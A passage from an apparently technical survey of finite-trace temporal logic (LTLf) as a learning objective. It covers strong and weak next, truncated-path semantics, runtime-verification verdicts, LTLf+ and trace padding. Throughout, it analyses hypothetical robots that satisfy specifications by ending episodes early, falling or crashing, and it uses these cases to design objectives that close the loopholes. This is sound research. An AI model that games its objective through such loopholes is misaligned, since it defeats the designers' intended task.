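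The third row is a mistake rather than a choice. *Xw closed* is true at the last position, so if a run ends with the valve open, the rule treats the valve as about to close. The strong next on the right side then fails because there is no next position. The mirror-image rule, written the same way, fails on every run that ends with the valve closed. The valve is always either open or closed, so no finite run satisfies both rules.

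The choice between strong and weak next on the right matters here because the right side refers to later positions than the left. De Giacomo and Vardi encode planning problems with rules of the form *G (X! A → X! E)*, meaning that if the next action is A, its effects E hold at the next step. Replacing *X! E* with *Xw E* in these rules would change nothing, since *X! A* already guarantees a next step.

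### Negation and the left side of an implication

Negation exchanges the two operators: ¬X! φ ≡ Xw ¬φ, and ¬Xw φ ≡ X! ¬φ. The left side of an implication is under a negation, because φ → ψ is equivalent to ¬φ ∨ ψ. A rule is therefore more lenient at the last step with a strong next on its left side than with a weak one. De Giacomo and Vardi's planning formulas also include *G (X! A → pre)*, which means that if action A comes next, its precondition must hold now. With *Xw A* instead, the left side would be true at the last step for every action, so a plan could end only in a state where the preconditions of all the actions held at once.

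A careless rewriting can reopen the final-step loophole. Suppose a designer has closed it with *G (door → X! shut)*, and a colleague prefers to write the rule as a prohibition: the robot must never open a door and then fail to shut it at the next step. The obvious formula is

G ¬(door ∧ X! ¬shut)

Suppose a colleague rewrites the rule *G (door → X! shut)* as the prohibition *G ¬(door ∧ X! ¬shut)*. The two are equivalent on infinite traces. On finite traces, *¬X! ¬shut* is *Xw shut*, so the new formula means *G (door → Xw shut)*, and a robot that ends the episode by opening the exit door satisfies it without shutting the door. A reader who checks for weak operators would miss the error, because the only next operator in the new formula is strong. The correct prohibition is *G ¬(door ∧ Xw ¬shut)*.

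De Giacomo and colleagues found the opposite error in the process language DECLARE, in a pattern meant to keep task b from coming directly after task a. Its formula, taken over from infinite traces, is *G (a ≡ X! ¬b)*. On a finite trace it also forbids a as the last task, because strong next requires a following task. They propose *G (a ≡ Xw ¬b)* instead, which allows a at the end. But *Xw ¬b* is always true at the last position, so the "if and only if" now requires the last task to be a. A plain implication, *G (a → Xw ¬b)*, expresses the intended rule.

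Tools that translate formulas have to account for negation exchanging strong and weak next. *A note on the reduction from LTLf to LTL* (Duret-Lutz, 2026) describes how Spot, a software library for temporal logic and automata, converts LTLf formulas into LTL. The conversion extends the finite trace forever and adds a proposition *alive*, which is true up to the old last position and false afterwards. *X! φ* becomes *X (alive ∧ φ)*, and *Xw φ* becomes *X (¬alive ∨ φ)*, so weak operators "allow a dead position as a trivial escape". The new version of the conversion has two procedures, one that outputs only strong operators and one that outputs only weak ones. At a negation, or on the left of an implication, each procedure calls the other on the subformula.

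### One letter for two operators

Papers and tools often write plain X for one of the two operators, but they differ on which. Bacchiani's paper uses X for strong next. Spot uses X for weak next and X[!] for strong next, according to its *Working with LTL formulas with finite semantics*. Copying the water tank rule unchanged from the paper into Spot would therefore give the fourth row of the table instead of the first, and a switch on the final step would satisfy the rule instead of breaking it.

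This difference has caused confusion. In *Issue in translation from LTLf*, a post to Spot's mailing list, Faella reported that the library seemed to translate *X p* wrongly, as *X (¬alive ∨ p)* instead of *X (alive ∧ p)*. He had read X as strong, following a paper that defines it that way, but Duret-Lutz replied that X is weak in Spot. Faella was planning to use Spot in a satisfiability checker, where the wrong reading could have changed the answers.

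The circles that logicians use for next also differ in meaning between papers. Campbell and Greenberg write an empty circle for strong next and a filled one for weak next. They note that Roşu, who first proved that a set of axioms for LTLf is complete, used the circles the other way round, and they swap his symbols when quoting him.

| | Strong next | Weak next |
|---|---|---|
| Bacchiani | X | no separate symbol |
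| Spot | X[!] | X |
| Li and colleagues | X | N |
| Campbell and Greenberg | ○ | ● |
| Roşu | ● | ○ |

Evaluating "next false" on a trace with a single position shows whether the operator is strong or weak. The result is true only if the operator is weak. In Spot, the formula must be written X(0), because the library parses X0 as the name of a proposition.

*Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) is about repairing a controller's specification after its environment does something the designers had assumed impossible. It defines weak next, weak until and a "weak eventually" for reasoning about finite traces. Weak eventually allows for φ to come true after the trace has stopped, which makes sense when an observer has seen only part of a longer run. It is defined as *true W φ*, which every trace satisfies because *true* holds at every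 position. If it were used as a training target, an agent would satisfy it whatever it did, even by ending the episode on the first step.

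## What verdict should a run get when it was cut off?

Neither *X!* nor *Xw* depends on why a run ended. Suppose the paint robot is halfway along its corridor, with no paint on the floor, when a technician switches it off. *F goal* is false on this run under LTLf, just as it is when the robot drives into the stairwell. Many people would accept that verdict for the stairwell run but object to it for the switched-off run, because the robot might still have reached the goal.

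### Runs that are over and runs that someone stopped

In *Reasoning with Temporal Logic on Truncated Paths*, Eisner, Fisman and colleagues (2003) distinguish two kinds of finite path, where a path is the sequence of states behind a trace. A maximal path ends in a state with no successor. A truncated path is finite but need not be maximal. The ordinary finite-trace semantics assumes a maximal path. That assumption holds for an episode that ends in a terminal state but not for one stopped by a time limit, and learning code records the difference with separate flags.

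The paper comes from hardware verification, where circuits are meant to run indefinitely but tools check only finite runs. A simulation stops when the test is over, and bounded model checking searches for violations only along paths up to a chosen length. When such a path ends with a request still waiting for its grant, an engineer might replace *U* with *W* in the formula so that the missing grant no longer counts as a failure. Eisner and colleagues advise against this because the formula describes the design, which stays the same however short the run is. They keep the formula and vary how it is evaluated.

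### Three views of the same formula

A truncated path may not settle whether the full path would satisfy a formula. If *p* has not yet held, *F p* might still come true, and if *q* has held so far, *G q* might still fail. Under the weak view a formula in doubt counts as true, and under the strong view it counts as false. The neutral view, which is the LTLf reading, requires as much evidence as a finite path can reasonably supply. A finite path can contain a step where *p* holds, so *F p* requires one. No finite path can prove that *q* will hold forever, so *G q* requires only that *q* has held at every step so far.

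| View | F p on a finite path | G q on a finite path |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | always true | true if *q* holds at every step |
| Neutral | true if *p* holds at some step | true if *q* holds at every step |
| Strong | true if *p* holds at some step | always false |

The formal definition gets these results by including positions past the end of the path, where only the empty path remains. The empty path satisfies every formula weakly and no formula strongly. *F goal* is weakly true on any finite path because *goal* holds weakly past the end. *G ¬spill* is never strongly true on a finite path because *¬spill* would also have to hold strongly past the end. Negation swaps the weak and strong views, so ¬φ holds weakly exactly when φ does not hold strongly.

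An operator's strength therefore matters only under the neutral view. Under the weak view, *U* behaves like *W* and *X!* like *Xw*, and under the strong view the weak operators behave like the strong ones. So the weak view reopens the final-step loophole that *G (door → X! shut)* closed under LTLf.

A formula and its negation can also both hold weakly. On a finite run that never visits the dock, *F goal* and its negation, *G ¬goal*, are both weakly true. A designer who rewarded weak satisfaction would reward this robot whether it was told to reach the dock or to stay away from it. Neither formula holds under the strong view.

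### What stopping sooner does under each view

Eisner and colleagues prove a strength theorem: a non-empty path that satisfies a formula strongly also satisfies it neutrally, and a path that satisfies it neutrally also satisfies it weakly. For any policy, the satisfaction probability is therefore lowest under the strong view and highest under the weak one. All three views agree on infinite paths, since these are never cut off.

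The prefix and extension theorem has two halves:

- A path satisfies φ weakly exactly when every prefix of the path does.
- A path satisfies φ strongly exactly when every extension of the path does.

A path satisfies a formula weakly if nothing on it counts as evidence against the formula. Cutting steps from the end can remove such evidence but can't create any. A path satisfies a formula strongly if it contains all the evidence needed to show that the formula holds, and adding steps can't change that.

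The first half means that an agent that can stop never loses a weak verdict by stopping sooner. Under the ordinary reading, this holds only for formulas built with *G*, *W* and weak next. Under the weak view, it holds for every formula, including *F goal* and *G (request → F served)*. Stopping any policy early can therefore raise its satisfaction probability but never lower it, as long as the label of the ending state doesn't break the formula.

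If a short run strongly satisfies a formula, every longer run that begins with it does too, so an agent never gains a strong verdict by stopping. Rewarding only strong satisfaction would therefore remove the incentive to end early for every formula. It would also make many formulas useless for training, because no finite run strongly satisfies an "always" formula. A robot judged on *G ¬spill ∧ F goal* would score 0 whatever it did. The formula *¬spill U goal* would still be usable, because a run strongly satisfies it once the robot reaches the dock without a spill.

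Eisner and Fisman write in a later handbook chapter, *Temporal Logic Made Practical*, that the strong view mainly serves as the dual of the weak view. It also has one direct use, in bounded model checking. If the checker finds a finite path that strongly satisfies the negation of a specification, every continuation of that path violates the specification, so the path is a real counterexample.

### Hardware resets

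A hardware reset returns a circuit to a known state and cancels any pending obligations. Engineers need to write this exception into specifications, because a request that arrives just before a reset will never be granted, and that isn't considered a fault. This is the closest engineering precedent for an agent that avoids an "eventually" requirement by ending its run.

Eisner and Fisman describe an operator for runs that are cut off, φ RESET *b*. It holds on a path if φ holds, or if *b* is true at some step and the path before that step satisfies φ weakly. Their example is a rule that whenever *p* holds, *q* must hold three steps later. On their path, *p* holds only at position 1 and the reset signal *rst* holds only at position 2. *q* is due at position 4 but never holds.

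Writing "the rule holds until *rst*" with weak until gives false. The rule must hold at every position before the reset, and it fails at position 1 because *q* is missing at position 4. The reset operator gives true, because the path up to position 1 ends before *q* is due. Weak until only limits where new obligations can arise, while the reset operator also cancels existing ones.

Two IEEE standards for specifying hardware, PSL and SVA, adopted versions of this semantics. It works well when the reset comes from outside the part of the circuit that the formula describes, but the definition doesn't require that. If a circuit could raise *rst* itself, it could clear each request by resetting right after it. It could also reset at position 0, where the path before the reset is empty and so weakly satisfies every formula, including those that no path could otherwise satisfy.

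The definition also leaves out the label of the step at which the reset occurs. If someone applied the operator to episodes and treated each terminal state as a reset, a run in ColourBomb would count only up to the cell before the bomb, so an agent that drove into the bomb would satisfy *G ¬bomb*.

Sugar 2.0, another hardware specification language, had a stricter rule, which Eisner and colleagues call the abort semantics. It requires that the path before the reset have at least one continuation that satisfies the formula. The two rules differ when an obligation was impossible from the start. Suppose a specification mistakenly requires that after every request the robot eventually stand at the dock with its lid both on and off. A run with one request followed immediately by a reset fails under the abort rule, because no continuation could have met the obligation, but passes under the reset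 rule. Under the reset rule, an agent could therefore take on a task it had no chance of completing and still pass by resetting.

The lenient rule makes it easier to check a design. Checking against formulas with the reset rule is PSPACE-complete, as it is for plain LTL. With the abort rule, the complexity grows by a further exponential with each level of nested resets.

### Verdicts that allow for doubt

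Runtime verification, which means checking a system with a monitor while it runs, has the same difficulty, since the monitor only ever has the beginning of a run. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2007) uses three verdicts. The verdict is true if every infinite continuation of the run so far satisfies the formula, false if none does, and inconclusive otherwise.

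For some formulas, the verdict is inconclusive after every finite run. *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2024) shows this for the response pattern, which for the paint robot is *G (request → F served)*. Any finite run could continue with endless requests and no service, which violates the formula, or with service at every step, which satisfies it.

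Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart's *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?* splits the inconclusive verdict in two. A run gets plain true or false if its future can't change the answer. Otherwise it gets "possibly true" or "possibly false", which the same researchers later renamed "presumably true" and "presumably false". The ordinary finite reading decides between them, so an unmet "eventually" is presumably false and an unbroken "always" is presumably true.

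The table compares the schemes on a run that ended with no spill and no visit to the dock. The response formula has two rows because its verdict can depend on whether a request is waiting.

| Formula | Weak | Neutral | Strong | Three-valued | Four-valued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G ¬spill | true | true | false | inconclusive | presumably true |
| F goal | true | false | false | inconclusive | presumably false |
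| G (request → F served), request pending | true | false | false | inconclusive | presumably false |
| G (request → F served), nothing pending | true | true | false | inconclusive | presumably true |

A spill makes *G ¬spill* false in every column, and a visit to the dock makes *F goal* true in every column. The schemes give different verdicts only when the steps before the cutoff don't settle whether the formula is true.

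A learning agent needs a numerical reward, so a designer who uses the three-valued scheme must still decide what reward to give an inconclusive run. Counting it as a success gives the verdicts in the weak column, and counting it as a failure gives those in the strong column. The only exceptions are formulas with a hidden contradiction or tautology. For example, *F (goal ∧ ¬goal)* is weakly true on every finite run, but it is false from the start under the three-valued scheme because no continuation can satisfy it.

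The four-valued scheme also has a weakness. Amjad and colleagues point out that the finite reading was made for completed traces, so using it to break ties on unfinished ones is ad hoc. In their example, a light blinks on and off without fail, and the specification *G F on* requires it to be on infinitely often. The verdict is "presumably true" if the observation ends while the light is on, and "presumably false" if it ends one step later. This is a nuisance for an observer, but an agent that chooses when the run ends can always get the better verdict by stopping while the light is on.

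The four verdicts that De Giacomo and colleagues use for business processes, temporarily and permanently true or false, resemble those of Bauer and colleagues. But De Giacomo and colleagues consider finite continuations of a run, because a business process is supposed to end, while Bauer and colleagues consider infinite ones. The two schemes therefore give different verdicts for the guard who must inspect two gates in endless alternation. No finite run meets those requirements, so the finite-trace monitor returns "permanently false" before the guard has taken a step. An infinite run can meet them, so the monitor of Bauer and colleagues returns "presumably false".

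### The same trace from two causes

None of these schemes can distinguish two runs that ended for different reasons but produced the same trace. Suppose the technician switches the paint robot off after a single step in one run, and the robot drives into the unlabelled stairwell at its first step in another. Both runs produce the trace {}, {}. Every column in the table depends only on the formula and the trace, so both runs get the same verdict in each. A designer therefore can't use any of these schemes to excuse the interruption and penalize the fall.

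The size of the problem depends on how often interruptions happen. Suppose the technician stops one crossing in four after its fifth step, and the specification is *G ¬spill ∧ F goal*. A crossing still takes ten steps with a 0.05 chance of a spill at each, and a robot that falls is lost before the technician can act.

| Scheme | Robot that tries to cross | Robot that falls at once |
|---|---|---|
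| Weak | true: 0.64 | true: 1 |
| Neutral | true: 0.45 | true: 0 |
| Strong | true: 0 | true: 0 |
| Three-valued | inconclusive: 0.64, false: 0.36 | inconclusive: 1 |
| Four-valued | presumably true: 0.45, presumably false: 0.19, false: 0.36 | presumably false: 1 |

The best policy under the weak view is to fall. The strong view gives a learner no useful feedback. The four-valued scheme separates completed crossings from falls, but puts the falls in the same class as clean crossings that the technician interrupted.

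The neutral view works best here because it ranks crossing above falling. But it still counts each interrupted run as the robot's failure, which can distort a comparison between policies that both try to cross. Left alone, a fast robot that crosses in five steps, with a 0.12 chance of a spill at each, satisfies the formula with probability 0.53, which is worse than the slow robot's 0.60. With the technician at work, the fast robot keeps its 0.53 because it arrives before any interruption, while the slow one drops to 0.45. Preferring the fast robot may be sensible if interruptions are just as common where the robot will eventually work, but the preference is an artefact if they happen only in the laboratory.

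Eisner and Fisman recommend the neutral view for a test that continues until the engineer can confirm the correct output, and the weak view for a test that may stop at any time. They write that the choice does not depend on the design. That is reasonable when the test determines when the run ends and the circuit has no influence over it. But a learning agent that can end the run by reaching a terminal state is in the position of both the circuit and the test. If an obligation is excused because its failure "is the fault of the test", the agent can escape the obligation by ending the run.

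Choosing the verdict by the cause of the end would avoid the worst of this, but the cause can be hard to assign. The robot that parks at the start until a time limit stops it has a truncated path, because the clock is external and the robot could have gone on. If the designer applies the weak view to all truncated runs, *F goal* is true for this robot, even though it never moved toward the dock. A limit of 50 steps leaves ample time for a ten-step crossing, so there is little reason to presume that a robot still short of the dock would have reached it, but a limit of eight steps stops every robot that needs ten, however well it drives.

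## Does it help to judge every prefix, or an endless run?

The schemes for cut-off runs treat the end of the trace as fixed. A designer can instead change which end points count, by requiring the formula to hold on one prefix of the run, on every prefix, or on a run that never ends. An agent that can end its own run benefits most from the one-prefix rule, because it can pick the prefix.

### Who picks the last step

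Algorithms for LTLf synthesis treat the search for a strategy as a game in which the agent and the environment each set some of the propositions at every step. Since LTLf is defined on finite traces, the game must end. Zhu and De Giacomo (2022), in *Act for Your Duties but Maintain Your Rights*, give the agent a stop action and allow only strategies that eventually use it and then do nothing else. They evaluate the agent's task on the play, which is the part of the trace before the first stop.

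The environment also has rules, such as "a robot that drives forward moves one cell", and it must obey them on every non-empty prefix. If the rules had to hold on only one prefix, the environment could obey them for one step and then break them. The agent may need many steps before it stops, and it has to be able to rely on the rules throughout.

This arrangement suits achievements. In Zhu and De Giacomo's example, a robot must clean a series of rooms and can't stop before they are clean. But the arrangement also lets an agent satisfy a prohibition easily by stopping early. To satisfy *G ¬spill*, the paint robot can do nothing for one step and then stop. If nobody can spill the paint in that first step, the play is {}, which satisfies the formula. Stopping is also a more reliable way to satisfy the formula than falling down the stairwell, because it adds no label to the trace. Falling adds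 the stairwell's label, which a designer could have made *spill*.

Some papers leave out the stop action. In *Symbolic LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis* (De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu, 2023), the agent and the environment produce an infinite trace, and the agent succeeds if some finite prefix satisfies the formula. *Incremental LTLf Synthesis* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues, 2026) uses the same condition and describes the agent as one that must eventually stop after completing its goal. The some-prefix and stop-action definitions agree on which formulas an agent can guarantee, because an agent with a stop action can stop at the first prefix that satisfies the formula. They can disagree about a particular run. If the robot spills at its fifth step and stops at its tenth, the run violates *G ¬spill* under the stop-action definition. It passes under the some-prefix definition because its one-step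 prefix contains no spill. Under that definition, *G ¬spill* only requires the robot not to spill at the first step.

The stop action also affects who is to blame for a spill. In *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf*, De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues (2024) call an agent inexcusably responsible for an outcome if another strategy would have avoided it and also avoids it against every environment where the agent's own strategy does. Stopping after one step avoids a spill against every environment. So if the robot sets out along the corridor and spills because someone bumps into it, by this definition it is inexcusably responsible because it set out at all. If the outcome to avoid is "no clean delivery", stopping at once never avoids it and so gives no ground for blame.

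### Letting the designer choose the prefixes

Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2024), in *LTLf+ and PPLTL+*, make the choice of prefixes part of the language. Their logic LTLf+ describes infinite traces by putting one of four quantifiers in front of an ordinary LTLf formula φ:

- ∃φ: some non-empty prefix satisfies φ.
- ∀φ: every non-empty prefix satisfies φ.
- ∀∃φ: infinitely many prefixes satisfy φ.
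- ∃∀φ: all but finitely many prefixes satisfy φ.

Designers can combine such formulas with "and", "or" and "not". Applying the definitions to three of the paint robot's formulas gives these meanings:

| Quantifier | G ¬spill | F goal | G (request → F served) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∃ | no spill at the first step | the robot reaches the dock at some point | at some step, no request is pending |
| ∀ | no spill ever | the robot starts at the dock | the robot serves every request at the step it arrives |
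| ∀∃ | no spill ever | the robot reaches the dock at some point | the robot serves every request sooner or later |
| ∃∀ | no spill ever | the robot reaches the dock at some point | the robot serves every request, and from some step on it does so at once |

Judging every prefix gives the prohibition its intended meaning but makes the other two formulas too strict. *F goal* would have to hold on the one-step prefix, so the robot would have to start at the dock. The response formula needs ∀∃, because a request can be pending for a while without anything being wrong.

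The position of the quantifier matters too. Aminof and colleagues put reaching a goal state and keeping a safety condition in one formula under ∃, which for the robot is *∃(F goal ∧ G ¬spill)*. The robot can still spill paint after the delivery, because the prefix that ends at the dock already satisfies the formula. Writing *∃ F goal ∧ ∀ G ¬spill* instead forbids later spills as well.

LTLf+ can express the same properties of infinite traces as LTL, but it has an advantage in synthesis. LTL synthesis requires a deterministic automaton over infinite traces, which is hard to build, whereas LTLf+ synthesis starts from finite-trace monitors and adjusts them. For ∀, the algorithm turns every non-accepting state into a trap, so one bad prefix makes the run fail. For ∃, it turns every accepting state into a trap, so one good prefix makes the run succeed. For ∀∃, the run must visit accepting states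 infinitely often, and for ∃∀ it may visit non-accepting states only finitely often. Synthesis takes doubly exponential time in the length of the formula in the worst case, as it does for LTL. Checking whether any trace satisfies a formula is harder than in LTL, because it is EXPSPACE-complete instead of PSPACE-complete.

*Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives* (2025) applies this recent language to Markov decision processes, the usual model of an environment with chance in it. *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (Weinhuber, Prokop and colleagues, 2026) gives the first translation from LTL into LTLf+. It first rewrites the LTL formula into a normal form, which can be exponentially longer, and then translates each part in linear time.

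Judging every prefix, or an infinite run, does not by itself stop an agent from ending its run. On a finite trace, judging *G ¬spill* on every prefix gives the same verdict as judging it once at the end, because every prefix of a trace without a spill is also without a spill. The falling robot's trace {}, {} has two non-empty prefixes, and both pass. On an infinite trace, the verdict depends on what the trace contains after the robot falls.

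### Repeating the dead state forever

The usual way to turn a finished episode into an infinite trace is to repeat the terminal state forever. (Learning algorithms use a similar absorbing state when they estimate values.) The falling robot then produces {}, {}, {}, and so on. *G ¬spill* is true on this trace because the robot stays at the bottom of the stairwell and never spills anything in the corridor. The exploit therefore works on infinite traces as well as finite ones.

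Judging an endless run can strengthen the incentive to end the episode early. Under a limit of 20 steps, the robot that had to wait at the dock while people bumped into it satisfied *G ¬spill ∧ F goal* with probability 0.36. Without a limit, the probability is 0, since 0.95ᵏ shrinks towards 0 as k grows. It is also 0 for a steadier robot with a risk of 0.001 per step, because any constant nonzero risk makes a spill certain over an endless run. But a robot that crosses, touches the dock and falls down the unlabelled stairwell beside it still satisfies the formula with probability 0.60.

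The result changes if the rule requires something that is false once the robot is dead. Let *upright* be true while the robot is standing on its wheels. After a fall, the trace is {upright} followed by endless empty labels, and *G upright* is false from the second position. LTLf also makes *G upright* false on the finite trace {upright}, {}, so the finite and infinite verdicts agree, as they did for *G lid*. Padding with empty labels changes the verdict when the finite trace has no label for the ending, as with a stop action. If the robot stops after one step, the play {upright} satisfies *G upright*, but the padded play does not.

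With this protection, a robot that delivers the paint and then stops also violates *G upright* on the padded trace, even though it never fell. To avoid this, the designer would have to label the successful ending *upright* or limit the rule to the time before delivery, for example with *upright U goal*.

Padding also determines whether obligations still pending at the end of the run are met. A robot that opens the exit door on its last step satisfies *G (door → Xw shut)* under LTLf. On the padded trace, the next step has an empty label, so *shut* is false there and the rule fails. Similarly, a request that was still waiting when the robot fell stays unserved forever. Under the weak view, neither case counts as a violation.

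The designer must also choose what the added steps contain. De Giacomo and colleagues, in *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces*, compare two options. One repeats the last label, which suits propositions that describe the state of the world. The other makes every proposition false, which they find more natural when propositions stand for actions, since no actions happen after the end. The wrong option can create a new exploit. Suppose *blocked* means the robot is standing in the way of a fire door, and the instruction is *F ¬blocked*. If the robot stops in front of the door, repeating the last label keeps *blocked* true and the formula false. If every proposition became false instead, the robot would satisfy the instruction as soon as the run ended, without moving.

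### Patrols

Some instructions have no end point, such as telling a patrol robot to visit the dock again and again, which LTL expresses as *G F dock*. On a finite trace, as the paint robot's trip to the dock showed, this formula is true exactly when *dock* holds at the last position. *F G dock* is true under the same condition, because it requires *dock* to hold from some position through the last one, and that position can be the last one itself.

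Artale and colleagues reduce *F G p* to *F (last ∧ p)* and describe the last step as a deadline. In their example, every reviewer reaches a moment after which all their submissions are eventually evaluated. On a finite trace, this condition requires only that every submission is evaluated at the last step.

People who model business processes use this collapse on purpose. *From Sound Workflow Nets to LTLf Declarative Specifications by Casting Three Spells* (2025) writes the rule that a process must end with task v as *G F v*. *Direct Encoding of Declare Constraints in ASP* (2024) notes that a formula with this finite-trace meaning has only infinite counterexamples under LTL but finite ones under LTLf.

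For the patrol robot, the collapse reduces the requirement to keep visiting the dock to a single visit at the end of the episode. Suppose the robot hits the dock hard enough to wreck itself and end the episode, and the final label is {dock}. The trace {}, {dock} satisfies *G F dock*. A robot that patrols properly for an hour but is halfway down the corridor when the episode ends violates it.

On an infinite trace, the crash violates *G F dock* if the steps after it have empty labels, because *dock* is true only once. But if the wreck lies at the dock and the designer pads the trace by repeating the label {dock}, *dock* is true forever and the crash satisfies *G F dock*. Excluding the exploit therefore requires both an infinite trace and a proposition that can't be true of a wreck, such as "the robot has just docked".

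### When padding changes nothing

Designers can test in advance whether padding a finite trace will change a formula's truth value. De Giacomo and colleagues call an LTLf formula insensitive to infiniteness if, for every finite trace, it has the same truth value on that trace as it has under LTL on the trace followed by {end} repeated forever. The new proposition *end* marks the added steps, where every other proposition is false.

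They developed the test because earlier researchers had assumed that all formulas behave this way. The designers of DECLARE's predecessor, for example, added an invisible "end" activity to every process model and then treated finite processes as infinite ones, which works for many formulas but not all.

The test compares a formula φ with a translation f(φ) that makes the added steps irrelevant. The translation adds "and not *end*" inside every "eventually", so an added step can't fulfil the requirement, and "or *end*" inside every "always", so an added step can't break it. The formula is insensitive exactly when φ and f(φ) agree on every infinite trace that reaches *end* and stays there with all other propositions false. Any LTL validity checker can decide this.

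Two of the robot's rules show how the test works:

- For *G ¬spill*, the translation is *G (¬spill ∨ end)*. At the added steps *spill* is false, so both formulas hold there, and they agree everywhere else too. The rule is insensitive.
- For *G lid*, the translation is *G (lid ∨ end)*. At the added steps *lid* is false and *end* is true, so the translation holds and the original fails. The rule is sensitive.

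Combining insensitive formulas with "not" and "and" gives another insensitive formula, so a designer can check a long specification piece by piece. If every piece is insensitive, padding with empty labels can't change any verdict. Both *F goal* and *G ¬spill ∧ F goal* are insensitive. A falling robot therefore gets the same verdicts on these formulas under LTLf as on padded infinite traces, so there is no reason to expect switching between the two to remove an exploit.

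The result for DECLARE is similar. De Giacomo and colleagues checked its eighteen constraint patterns with the model checker NuSMV and found seventeen insensitive. These include all fourteen patterns satisfied by an uneventful run of two or more steps, so a process that does nothing and then ends still satisfies them after padding.

Padding does not help when a guard must alternate forever between inspecting two gates. De Giacomo and colleagues found this specification insensitive as well. Since no finite run satisfies it, no padded finite run does either, and only a run that actually continues can. Padding turns a finished run into an infinite trace, but the guard can keep inspecting only in an environment without terminal states.

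### What infinite objectives cost a learner

Infinite-trace objectives are also harder to learn. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) ask when a learner can guarantee a good policy after finitely many interactions with an unknown environment. Their standard is PAC ("probably approximately correct"). For any tolerance ε and failure probability δ, the learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, output a policy whose satisfaction probability is within ε of the best possible. The number of interactions may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the environment.

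They prove that learners can meet this standard for an LTL formula if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether the formula holds. This condition is true of "the lid is on for the first two steps" but not of *F goal*, *G ¬spill* or patrols, so learners cannot meet the standard even for some of the simplest specifications.

Their explanation uses two environments that look alike, which can be pictured as a robot facing two buttons. Each press of one button opens a door to the dock with probability p, and each press of the other opens a trapdoor with probability p. Otherwise nothing happens. The robot doesn't know which button is which. For *F goal*, the best policy is to keep pressing the right button, which succeeds with probability 1 however small p is. A robot that presses only the wrong button never reaches the dock.

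After N presses, the probability that the robot has seen either door open is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is one in a million and N is 10,000, this is about 0.01. In the other 99 per cent of cases the robot can only guess, and is wrong half the time. For any fixed N, a smaller p makes a wrong guess more likely, so no number of presses is enough for every environment. The formula "never fall through the trapdoor" has the same problem.

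A fixed horizon removes the problem because mistakes then matter less. If the robot has only 50 steps to reach the dock and p is one in a million, the right button succeeds with probability about 0.00005 and the wrong one with probability 0, so a policy that picks the wrong button is still within almost any tolerance of the best policy.

The theorem concerns guarantees that hold in every environment, so a learner may still do well in a particular one. If the designer knows that p is at least 0.01, the probability that neither door has opened after 1,000 presses is at most about 0.00004. Yang and colleagues list assumptions like this among the ways around their result. Other researchers accept confidence intervals that may be uninformative, or replace LTL with a related objective. Alur and colleagues proved a weaker version of the theorem at about the same time.

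One replacement is geometric LTL (GLTL), a discounted variant of LTL that Littman and colleagues argued for in 2017. Each temporal operator has a fixed probability of expiring at every step. An "always" that expires before being violated counts as true, and an "eventually" that expires before being satisfied counts as false. Events in the distant future therefore matter little, which makes learning from finite experience easier.

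GLTL reduces the penalty for staying in service but still rewards leaving. Suppose the "always" in *G ¬spill* expires with probability 0.01 after each clean step. A robot that waits at the dock, with a spill risk of 0.05 per step, satisfies the formula with probability about 0.16, compared with 0 under plain LTL. A robot that falls at the start still satisfies it with probability 1.

A designer can get much of the benefit of infinite traces without this learning problem by padding every episode to a fixed length. For a patrol, the specification could require a docking in each of the first five blocks of ten steps. The verdict is always settled after 50 steps, so the objective is in the class that Yang and colleagues prove learnable. A robot that docks once and then crashes will fail in the second block, as long as the padding steps don't count as dockings. But the designer has to choose the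 number of blocks, and the specification no longer requires anything of the robot after step 50.

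## How do learning algorithms value the end of an episode?

Padding specifies what a trace contains after the run is over. A learning algorithm similarly needs a numerical value for what follows the end of the run, because it chooses actions by estimating the rewards that will follow them. The value of a state, V(s), is the expected sum of the rewards from that state onwards, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives 100 steps later counts for about 0.37.

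Most algorithms start learning from an episode before it finishes. When the agent moves from s to s′ and receives a reward r, the algorithm computes a learning target, r + γV(s′), and shifts V(s) towards it. This is called bootstrapping, because the current estimate V(s′) stands in for rewards that the agent has not yet received. The data contain no rewards after the last step of an episode, so the code needs a rule for what to use in place of V(s′).

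### Termination and truncation

Gymnasium, an open-source library that provides a standard interface between environments and learning algorithms, has two separate signals for the end of an episode. The paper *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski et al., 2024) defines termination as an end that depends on the state the agent has reached, which usually means that it has succeeded or failed. Truncation occurs when the episode could have continued but time ran out. The library's predecessor, OpenAI Gym, did not clearly separate the two. Terminated and truncated episodes correspond roughly to the maximal and truncated paths of hardware verification.

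Each signal has its own learning target:

- at a termination, the target is r;
- at a truncation, the target is r + γV(s′), as on any ordinary step.

A terminated agent will receive no more rewards, so the code sets the value of its future to zero. A truncated agent would have gone on collecting rewards, so the code uses V(s′), the best available estimate of them. Towers and colleagues give the example of a race with a fixed number of laps. If the finish is a termination, the agent can cross the line at a speed that would make it crash a moment later, because the episode ends first. If the finish is a truncation, the agent learns to drive as though the race went on, and gives up some speed near the end.

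With a temporal specification, V must also depend on the monitor's state, so the target at a truncation is r + γV(s′, q′), where q′ is the monitor's state at s′. Suppose a clock stops the paint robot five steps into its ten-step crossing, and the only reward is 1 for reaching the dock without a spill. Ignoring the discount, a robot that hasn't spilled still has a 0.77 chance of the reward, and a robot that has spilled has none. An estimate that leaves out q converges to the average for all robots that get this far, about 0.60, which is too high for a robot that has spilled.

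Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, prove a similar result for episodes that an outside observer may stop. In their model, the chance of a stop depends on the total cost of the agent's past behaviour. If the costs are known, an agent that considers only its current state and the running total can do as well as one that remembers everything. For a temporal logic formula, the monitor's state serves the same purpose as the running total.

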